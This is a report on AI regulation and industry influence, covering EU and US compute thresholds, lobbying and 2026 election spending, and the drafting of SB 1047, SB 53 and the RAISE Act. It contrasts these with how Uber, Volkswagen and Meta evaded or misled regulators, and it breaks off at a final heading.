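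A developer could deliberately stay below the EU's threshold. The company in the earlier example could cut its training text from 10 trillion tokens to 5.5 trillion, which would bring the total down to 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. The model would lose some capability. Splitting the training into stages wouldn't work, because the Act's preamble counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards one total.

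Staying below the threshold also achieves less in Europe than in California, because the Commission can still designate a model below it as a systemic risk. In California, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations falls outside SB 53 however dangerous it is. Even so, a company competing to build the best model in the world is unlikely to make it worse to avoid a $1 million penalty. Companies some way behind the leaders have more reason to stay below the threshold, since the duties may cost them more than a slightly weaker model would.

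Regulators may also struggle to detect a company that understates its compute. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several campaign groups and researchers complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify compute claims itself.

The revenue thresholds create a different gap. SB 53 counts the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that sells nothing in 2026 and earns $2 billion in 2027 does not become "large" until January 2028. The law also counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the threshold by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary.

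A laboratory that sells nothing could stay outside the rules for much longer. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while saying that it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. If such a company trained a model above 10^26 operations and used it only internally, California would not require a framework or a summary of the risks from internal use, because those duties apply only to large developers. Nor would the company need to produce a transparency report, which is due only when a developer releases a model. It would have to report incidents but do little else. In the EU, the company could argue that it had placed nothing on the market.

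### Leaving a market, or changing the product everywhere

Moving a company's headquarters does little to avoid the AI Act, since the Act covers foreign providers that sell in the EU. Withholding a model from the EU works better because the company has then not placed it on the European market, although the rule on systems whose output reaches the EU may still apply.

Technology companies have withheld AI products from Europe several times, mostly because of older laws or laws on other subjects:

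- Google left the EU out when it expanded its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries and territories in May 2023. It launched there two months later, after changes made in response to privacy regulators.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms. They reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American release.
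- Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because of Europe's "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its main difficulty was privacy law on training data. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models directly.

Tom's Hardware reports complaints that the AI Act, too, delays Europeans' access to the most advanced models. A delay can mean a law is working if the company spends the time fixing the product. But withholding a product protects Europeans only from harms that come from using it themselves, and somebody elsewhere could still use the same model to attack a European hospital's computers.

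Leaving the EU altogether is harder than threatening to, because a company that left would give up a market of about 450 million people to its competitors. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later signed the code of practice.

The size of the European market can also spread its rules abroad, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". When a company finds it cheaper to make one product than several, it may follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. Foreign legislatures may also copy the European rules.

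Whether this happens with AI depends on what a company can cheaply vary between countries. Training separate frontier models for Europe and America would be very expensive, so Americans will often use the same model that a company tested for the AI Office. Product features are much easier to vary. After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training, but added an age check only for Italians. OpenAI may have planned the global setting anyway.

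The AI Act's effect abroad is harder to establish. Several companies that signed the code were testing for severe risks and publishing safety frameworks before it existed, so not all of their present conduct can be credited to the EU. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) still treated the Brussels effect as an open question in September, a month after enforcement began. Clearer evidence would be a company that adopted a safeguard because the AI Office demanded it and then kept it in countries where no law required it.

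## How do AI companies influence the rules, and does it work?

Some gaps in AI law match what companies asked for while legislators were drafting it. In 2021 Google told the EU that open-source software should be outside the AI Act, and the finished Act exempts much of it, as Yew and Judge point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). But GitHub, Hugging Face and several non-profit groups later asked for much the same thing, so the match doesn't prove that Google's request led to the exemption. AI companies have clearly won changes to draft laws by negotiating with the people who write them, but their election spending has had less visible results.

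### How companies reach officials

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each of them a list of industry's methods for influencing policy and asked which mattered most.

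Agenda-setting, which means shaping which questions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company does this when it argues that regulation would benefit China, or publishes a safety policy that legislators use as their starting point. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. OpenAI, for example, disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. One former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics.

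Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One of the three, an economist, thought it made little sense when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts didn't believe that industry had captured American AI policy.

The study reports what informed outsiders believed in early 2024. It doesn't measure how often each method works, and it predates the large political campaigns of 2026. Only four experts called donations an important method at the time, though another expected them to become one.

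### What companies put in writing

American agencies generally have to consider written public comments before they issue a rule. Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in the 13,698 comments submitted in response to 40 federal requests for comment on AI. They removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared different kinds of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

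Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited laws and court cases about three times as often as businesses did, perhaps because companies describe their experience and leave the legal argument to their associations.

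Businesses also did not cite their own work unusually often. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone give industry an information advantage.

However, citations are a poor measure of that advantage. A company's most valuable information, such as its own test results, is often unpublished, so there is nothing to cite. The study also couldn't measure whether any comment changed a rule. It cites earlier research on 854 federal rules, where about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text, so even a long discussion of a comment doesn't show that the comment had any effect.

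### Money spent on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the first quarter, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, by Fortune's count (2026).

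These totals overstate the effort companies put into fighting AI safety rules, because companies lobby on many subjects. In early 2026, OpenAI's lobbying included copyright and cloud computing, and Microsoft's included tax and software patents, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

The totals also don't show what a company lobbied for. Anthropic has supported stricter rules than OpenAI has, yet it spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 ($3.53 million compared with $2.22 million), according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

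Industries threatened by AI also lobby. Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers spent more on registered lobbyists in 2025 than Anthropic did. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator could serve such groups, including lawyers, media companies and healthcare firms. Strict rules, like weak ones, may therefore protect particular groups' incomes.

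In Europe, industry dominates access to senior officials. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the European Commission in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, estimated in 2025 that the whole digital industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, a third more than two years earlier. That figure covers lobbying on all digital laws, most of it unrelated to frontier models.

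### The 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. Two networks of these committees fought over AI in 2026. The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They date from when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

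| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its co-founder Dario Amodei; other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
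| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future won a larger share of its races mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. It did badly in close races. Its best-known loss was in South Carolina, where Republican Darline Graham lost a Senate seat in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million supporting her. Democrats did very well everywhere that year, so her defeat, like the wins in safe seats, is weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

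By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis included in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The two networks spent most heavily on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, which received $21.3 million (42%) of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, ran in that primary and lost to Micah Lasher in June.

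Bores, who wrote a law that Leading the Future disliked, lost even though almost twice as much of this money supported him as opposed him, by NDTV Profit's figures. The group could claim a win, but the result is poor evidence that money decides such races. It did show other legislators that sponsoring an AI bill can bring an $8 million campaign against them. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, is quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* as saying the aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers into leaving AI safety alone. If this works, the effect will be hard to measure, because it will consist of bills that nobody introduces.

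AI companies' efforts to influence the rules didn't work on everyone. Scott Wiener, who sponsored California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". This is wrong about the two networks, since Public First reported spending more than its rival, but closer to the truth about individual donors. Miller and colleagues count $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, mainly to Republicans, and $50 million from Brockman and his wife, though these donors had interests besides AI rules.

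### The AI Act, 2022 to 2023

Drafts of a law are better evidence of influence than spending totals because they show what changed and when. The fight over general-purpose models in the AI Act had two stages.

In its December 2022 position, the Council wanted to apply the Act's high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. OpenAI had already argued against this in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, saying that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023. Parliament's text of the same month gave the developers of "foundation models" separate duties, including assessing and reducing risks with the help of independent experts, rather than treating these models as high-risk by default.

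OpenAI therefore got what it had asked for on that point, but there were good reasons to make the change even without lobbying. It would be odd to apply the rules for recruitment software to a text model just because an employer might use it to sort job applications.

The second stage came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. Mistral, a French company, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, stood to benefit. Mistral's lobbyists included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had helped found the company. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described lobbyists in Europe appealing to national interests and trying to widen the open-source exemption and raise the compute threshold.

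The companies failed to keep binding duties and fines out of the final Act, but they did better on the details. Parliament wanted every developer of a foundation model to assess and reduce risks, whereas the final Act requires this only for systemic-risk models. It also exempts many open-source developers from some of the paperwork. These concessions spared smaller European developers a lot of work, which was one of the French government's aims. Mistral lobbied for lighter rules, but the government also wanted a national AI champion, so it's hard to say how much the lobbying added.

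### California's SB 1047

The clearest evidence that a company's request changed a bill comes from SB 1047. As introduced in February 2024, the bill would have created a state division to oversee frontier models, required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before anybody was hurt.

Anthropic wrote to legislators in July that it would support the bill if they amended it. The company asked them to drop the new division and to have the state penalise developers for actual disasters, not for failing to follow prescribed steps. In August Wiener removed the division and the perjury provision. He also limited civil penalties to cases where a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat, and said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. The company then wrote to the governor that the bill's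 benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill, according to Yew and Judge. Elon Musk supported the bill. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom's main stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and puts its heaviest duties on even fewer companies. The same objection would apply to SB 53, so it was probably not the deciding reason for the veto.

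SB 53, which became law, is much weaker than SB 1047, the bill the industry had fought, mainly because it demands less of developers. SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Its penalties would have gone up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. SB 53 mainly holds developers to their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million.

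Besides companies, several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, and some prominent academics opposed SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended starting with transparency, which SB 53 does. Lobbying by companies may have influenced the veto, but Newsom might have vetoed the bill without it.

### New York's RAISE Act

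New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill's central rule prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version has no such rule and, like California's law, lets each company set its own standard. Its maximum penalties are also 90% lower.

The amendments also changed the definition of a large developer. The June bill used spending on training, with a threshold of $100 million, while the final law uses revenue, with a threshold of $500 million. The June bill would therefore have covered a laboratory that spent billions on training even if it had no revenue.

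Some changes made the bill stricter. The final law covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from a minimum of 100 in the June bill. It also lets a regulator write further rules, and it keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Most of the weakening of New York's law came from Governor Hochul's use of California's SB 53 as her model, so the changes developers had won in California shaped it too. One successful negotiation can therefore affect several states, especially when companies can also argue for uniform rules.

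Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that Bores would be its first target, a month before Hochul signed the act. The announcement might have made her more cautious. But President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws eight days before she signed, which gave her another reason to choose a text that a Democratic governor had already defended. The timing doesn't show whether the announcement or the order influenced her choice.

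### What would show that influence worked?

The three episodes meet different parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires a loss to the public, a gain to the industry and evidence that the industry caused the shift in policy.

The August amendments to SB 1047 are strong evidence of influence, since Anthropic asked for specific changes and the sponsor made them and credited the company. Whether the amendments harmed the public is debatable. Anthropic argued that prescriptive rules would be a mistake while the science of testing was so young, and the bill never took effect. Removing the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably dangerous deployments is easier to call a loss for the public, but there is less evidence that companies caused the removal. Companies won concessions in the AI Act but lost the main argument. This looks like weak capture at most, since the Act is still worth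 having.

Many claims about AI lobbying show only that policy suited the industry. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, for example, correctly observes that recent American policy "mirrored the interests" of the companies that spent most. But policy would also match those interests without any lobbying if the government already favoured light regulation.

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identify 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common kinds include contentious readings of existing law and efforts to shape public debate. Their count shows how widespread these practices are, but an argument in a newspaper hasn't necessarily changed a rule. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews were more cautious about the word "capture".

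The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws almost unanimously, despite support from large technology companies. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, agrees that companies clearly lost that fight. She still thinks the second quarter of 2026 was good for them because little else changed in regulation, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays her comments to the Financial Times. She attributes the lack of firm federal rules to their lobbying. Lobbying may explain some of it, but Congress also fails to pass laws on subjects where no rich industry opposes them.

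Researchers could judge companies' influence more easily if they compared what each company asked for with what each draft contained, including the requests that failed. A company that got five of its 50 requests had little influence, even if the five look impressive when listed alone. Researchers can use official comments and published letters to make this comparison for part of the record, but private meetings usually leave nothing to compare.

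Comparing drafts also misses agenda-setting, the method that experts mentioned most. If a company has persuaded legislators before they write the first draft, the text won't change afterwards. For example, the American frontier AI laws all require companies to write safety frameworks, which the companies had already started doing on their own.

### Do safety arguments serve the companies?

Yew and Judge argue that safety work can weaken regulation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 distinguished between technology that helps people avoid a law and lobbying that changes the law. In their view, AI companies now also use technical safety work to change the law.

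Their best example is evaluations, the tests that measure whether a model has dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add specific safeguards if a model shows certain abilities. But they also call the science of testing "nascent" when they ask governments to hold back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument about SB 1047, writing that the early state of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more credible while legislation is delayed.

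The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because a test can be good enough to justify a company's precautions and still too crude to write into a statute that may last for decades. But the combination suits the companies, because it leaves them in charge in the meantime. Yew and Judge say that these techniques may still work as protection, but that officials should also ask who benefits.

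A related argument, in Stigler's tradition, is that large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to obtain rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. The industry's response to SB 1047 is evidence against this. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, yet large parts of the industry opposed it "with all their might", in the words of the AI Now Institute. If the largest companies had wanted safety rules as a barrier against competitors, they should have welcomed the bill. The argument fits better with the licensing that Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate in May 2023, because a licence could be much harder for a small company to get.

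AI companies also disagree with one another too much to be treated as a single group. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposite sides of the Bores primary. One former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies that support regulation want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to pay for it too. This explains why a company with a published safety framework would support a law that requires one. The public may still benefit from such a law if the practice is good and competitors would otherwise skip it.

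Some advocates of industry involvement reply that regulators need the companies' help. A contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* argues that excluding industry from the discussion leads to "ignorant policy" and to rules that are already out of date when they are introduced. That is a serious risk when companies hold most of the test results. Dickinson sees the same dependence as a reason to expect regulatory capture, since the companies with the expertise also have the most at stake. Both are right, so officials should keep listening to companies while hiring enough experts to check the companies' claims.

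A company's motives don't settle whether a danger is real. Researchers with no shares in any AI company make many of the same arguments, and evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon is just as strong if the developer profits from publishing it. Motives matter more when judging the remedy a company proposes. If a company supports a rule it already follows, that is weak evidence of good faith, because it would have to change little. Much stronger evidence would be support for letting outsiders penalise the company before anything went wrong, but in 2024 Anthropic asked California to drop that power, among others.

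## How did earlier technology firms get around regulators?

AI companies have mostly tried to influence rules before those rules took effect. Uber and several other firms of the 2010s instead started businesses that the law restricted, then got the law changed. Some firms also misled the officials checking on them. Volkswagen used software that recognised an emissions test, and internal Meta documents raise the question of whether Meta did something similar with scam advertisements.

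### Starting first and changing the law later

In what Barry and Pollman call regulatory entrepreneurship, a firm usually starts by entering a market without asking permission. It then tries to grow "too big to ban", often at a loss, and asks its customers to defend it when regulators act.

At times Uber cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. Every new passenger was also someone who would complain if the city took Uber away. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on Uber in 2015, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app. Customers who pressed it saw a predicted wait of 25 minutes and a link to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

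Virginia gave in even faster. Its motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating. Uber then sent its customers the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds wrote to him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary told the department to leave the drivers alone.

Barry and Pollman think the strategy suits only certain businesses. The firm must be able to add customers quickly and cheaply, as a software company can, unlike an advertising agency. It must also be able to reach those customers easily, and it helps to know where they live so that the firm can direct their complaints to the right politicians. The product also needs broad appeal. Affluent customers are useful because American policy tends to follow the preferences of high earners, but television advertisements work better when they feature a driver who depends on the income.

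Whether a company ignores a rule depends as much on the law as on the company's business. If the only penalty is a fine on the company, it may simply pay. The threat of prison is a stronger deterrent. In some states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and mobile payment companies have been more careful as a result.

City and state rules are also easier targets than national ones, because campaigns cost less and a firm can choose where to campaign. When Portland, Oregon, resisted Uber, the company opened across the river in Washington state and in the city's suburbs. The mayor complained that the company had "surrounded us".

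Angry customers sway politicians more easily than judges. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, had enthusiastic users, but both lost copyright cases in federal court and went bankrupt. Some firms have won, as the makers of video recorders did in the Supreme Court in 1984.

AI developers meet the business conditions well, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots through an app or an account. But the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require testing plans and reports, and complying doesn't take a product away from anyone. Customers would have much more reason to protest if the EU's AI Office ordered a company to withdraw a model they used every day at work.

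### What Uber hid, and from whom

In March 2017 the New York Times reported that Uber had been using a program called Greyball to deceive officials since at least 2014. Uber picked out accounts that it believed belonged to inspectors or police officers. Those users saw a false version of the app, with cars that did not exist, or a driver accepted their request and then cancelled, so inspectors couldn't catch illegal rides by ordering them.

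Portland's own investigation found that Uber had blocked 17 accounts over two weeks in December 2014, refusing 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. The numbers are small, but a city with only a few inspectors can't enforce much if none of them can get a ride.

Uber first defended its Greyball program as a way to refuse service to people who broke its terms of use, including those who meant to harm drivers and opponents who helped officials set up "stings". Within a week, it said it would stop using the program against regulators.

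In July 2022, the Uber Files, a leak of internal records from 2013 to 2017, showed that the concealment had gone further. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, examined the records with media partners including the Guardian. It found that Uber had shown officials the false app in the Netherlands, Belgium, Russia, Bulgaria, Denmark, Spain and other countries. In Denmark, staff discussed making the app useless to anyone near a police station.

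The records also describe a "kill switch", which cut an office's computers off from the company's servers so that investigators could not get at the documents. Uber used it during raids in at least six countries: France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Hungary, Romania and India. During a raid in Amsterdam, Uber's founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wrote "Please hit the kill switch ASAP". While about 25 police officers were searching the Paris office in March 2015, the lobbyist Mark MacGann reported that the officers would find little because the company had already cut off access.

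Uber was meanwhile spending heavily to win over the governments whose inspectors it was avoiding. It proposed a $90 million budget for lobbying and related work in 2016, and compiled a list of more than 1,850 people and organisations to influence. Its executives met public officials more than 100 times between 2014 and 2016, including 12 meetings with European Commission representatives that had not been public.

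Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister, was one of Uber's most useful contacts. In October 2015 the police in Marseille suspended UberX, Uber's most popular service, in parts of the city. MacGann texted Macron, who replied that he would look into it personally. That evening the police began to back down, and their new order twelve days later applied only to unlicensed drivers. In an internal update, Uber credited "intense pressure from Uber" for the change. The local authorities denied that Macron's ministry had pressed them, and ICIJ doesn't establish what Macron did after the text, so the sequence of events suggests that he intervened but doesn't prove it.

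The European Commission refused to let Neelie Kroes, a former vice-president, join Uber's advisory board during the 18 months when Commission rules restricted her lobbying. According to the leaked documents, she pressed members of the Dutch government during that time to make the regulator and police "back off". Kroes says she had no formal or informal role at Uber until the period ended.

Uber's spokeswoman, Jill Hazelbaker, acknowledged "mistakes" and "missteps". She said that 90% of Uber's employees had joined since Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017, and that the company had not used a kill switch against regulators since then. Kalanick's spokeswoman denied that he had authorised any obstruction of justice. She said the system deleted no data and had the approval of Uber's lawyers, and she questioned whether the documents were authentic.

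Uber, which investors had valued at more than $60 billion, faced mostly small penalties. In 2016 a Paris court fined the company €800,000, half of it suspended, over its unlicensed UberPOP service, and fined two of its executives. Chicago's ethics board fined David Plouffe, an Uber executive who had managed Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, $90,000 for illegally lobbying the mayor. The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into Greyball but announced no charges. The most serious consequence came in London, where the transport regulator refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, partly because of how the company had explained Greyball. A court gave Uber a 15-month licence the following year.

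### Proposition 22

By 2020 Uber's main dispute in California was about labour law. A state law known as AB 5 had made it much harder to treat drivers as independent contractors, who don't get the minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance that employees do. Uber and its rival Lyft continued to do so, and in August 2020 a judge ordered them to stop. Both companies said they would have to suspend their services in the state, but an appeals court put the order on hold just before it took effect.

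By then, Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies had taken the question to voters, spending about $205 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt their drivers from AB 5. They spent roughly ten times as much as their opponents, and the campaign was the most expensive for a ballot measure in California's history at the time. The companies also campaigned through their own apps. The measure passed in November 2020 with about 59% of the vote. It kept drivers as contractors but gave them some benefits, including minimum earnings for the time they spent on trips.

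A trial judge struck Proposition 22 down in 2021. An appeals court restored most of it in 2023, and in July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld it.

Unlike Greyball, the Proposition 22 campaign was lawful and public, and voters decided the outcome. It's hard to know how much the companies' spending mattered. Barry and Pollman describe a group that spent more than $20 million on a failed 2015 measure to legalise marijuana in Ohio, which would have given the group's backers a monopoly on growing it. A more lasting concern is that the legislature can amend Proposition 22 only with a seven-eighths majority, and only in keeping with its purpose. The companies had obtained a rule that lawmakers could hardly revise, whatever they later learned about its effects.

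### Passing the regulator's test

Volkswagen is a carmaker, not a technology firm in the usual sense, but its case shows how a product can pass an official test and still break the rule. American regulators checked cars' emissions in a laboratory. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

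Researchers discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to hold them up as an example to Europe. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure three cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests.

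The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its diesels for the following year without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used in the deception.

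Road tests raised questions about Volkswagen's emissions, but the company might have kept blaming technical problems if regulators had not been able to keep its new cars off the market. The three American frontier AI laws don't give officials the power to keep a new AI model off the market.

Meta's case is less clear. Malay Mail's *'Not findable'* (2026) reprints a Reuters report from 31 December 2025 on internal Meta documents about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser, which would probably have reduced fraud but also cost it revenue. Its staff had noticed that Japanese regulators judged its progress by searching the Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms.

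Meta worked out which searches people in Japan used to find scams, ran them repeatedly and deleted the suspicious advertisements that came up. According to the documents, the aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After some months, the searches turned up fewer than 100 scam advertisements in one week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. The responsible ministry declined to comment, so it is uncertain whether the cleaner results influenced the decision. Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

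Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called this "regulatory theater" (Carrier Management, 2025). Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. He also said that verification is "not a silver bullet". Meta says user reports of scams fell by 50% in a year, according to Blaze Media's *Meta accused of deleting scam ads to dodge government regulation*.

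Stone is right that deleting a scam protects people. But suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulator's usual searches find 200 of them. Deleting those 200 reduces the regulator's count to zero and leaves 98% of the scams in place, so the searches are no longer a fair sample of the whole platform. The fall in users' reports is better evidence for Meta, because what users report doesn't depend on the regulator's search terms. However, the figure comes from Meta, and many victims never report anything.

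The two cases also differ in law. Volkswagen broke a clear ban on such software and pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017. Removing scam advertisements is legal, so the complaint against Meta is about what it let regulators believe. The European Commission has since called for better checks on advertisers in its preliminary findings against Meta in December 2026, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

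### Is it wrong to break a bad rule?

The main ethical objection to Uber's strategy is that it takes a decision away from the public. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, Hughes bases this objection on fairness. A business expects others to respect its property, including money and financial assets, which exist only because the law defines them. Regulations belong to the same body of law, since they set the terms on which companies may use their property to compete. A company that ignores taxi rules while expecting the police to protect its bank account is asking others to accept limits that it won't accept itself.

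Hughes argues that a company must obey a regulation it dislikes if people can defend the regulation reasonably and in good faith, if there is a democratic way to change it, even a flawed one, and if the company relies on substantial property rights of its own. He thinks breaking segregation laws was admirable because nobody could reasonably defend them. He concludes that Uber was wrong to operate illegally in Philadelphia, although he seriously doubts that the city's taxi rules were just. In Miami-Dade County, Uber and Lyft paid about $4 million in fines as a cost of doing business, and officials eventually legalised both.

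Defenders of such companies reply that the rules often protected incumbents, as Stigler's theory would predict. In the 75 years before Barry and Pollman wrote, the number of taxi licences in New York rose only from about 12,000 to about 13,000. Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four years. The shortage of taxis was worth a lot to each licence owner and harmed each passenger only a little, so owners fought to keep it and passengers rarely organised against it. In such a city, the democratic process may never change the rules to let a newcomer in.

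That is a good argument for a start-up with no influence, but it had become a poor one for Uber by 2016, when the company was planning to spend $90 million on lobbying and its chief executive was meeting prime ministers.

A second defence is that breaking the rules gave lawmakers information. Before Uber existed, no city council could know how many people would ride with unlicensed drivers or how safe they would be. A council that watches an illegal service operate for a year can write a better law than one that has to guess. This may justify some open defiance, but it doesn't justify concealment, which keeps that information from lawmakers. Greyball kept officials from seeing how the service worked, and in 2016 California's regulator fined an Uber subsidiary $7.6 million for failing to hand over required data on its rides.

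Barry and Pollman credit these companies with challenging some bad rules, but they warn that a company seeks rules that serve its own interests rather than society's. Uber often pushed for less insurance and lighter background checks on drivers than regulators wanted. Tesla fought state laws against selling cars directly to customers and won an exception in New Jersey that in practice covered only Tesla.

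They add that customers' support is a poor guide when much of the harm falls on other people or when customers don't understand the risk. Both problems apply to advanced AI, because a model can harm people who never use it, and its users can't easily judge the risk.

### How the cases came to light

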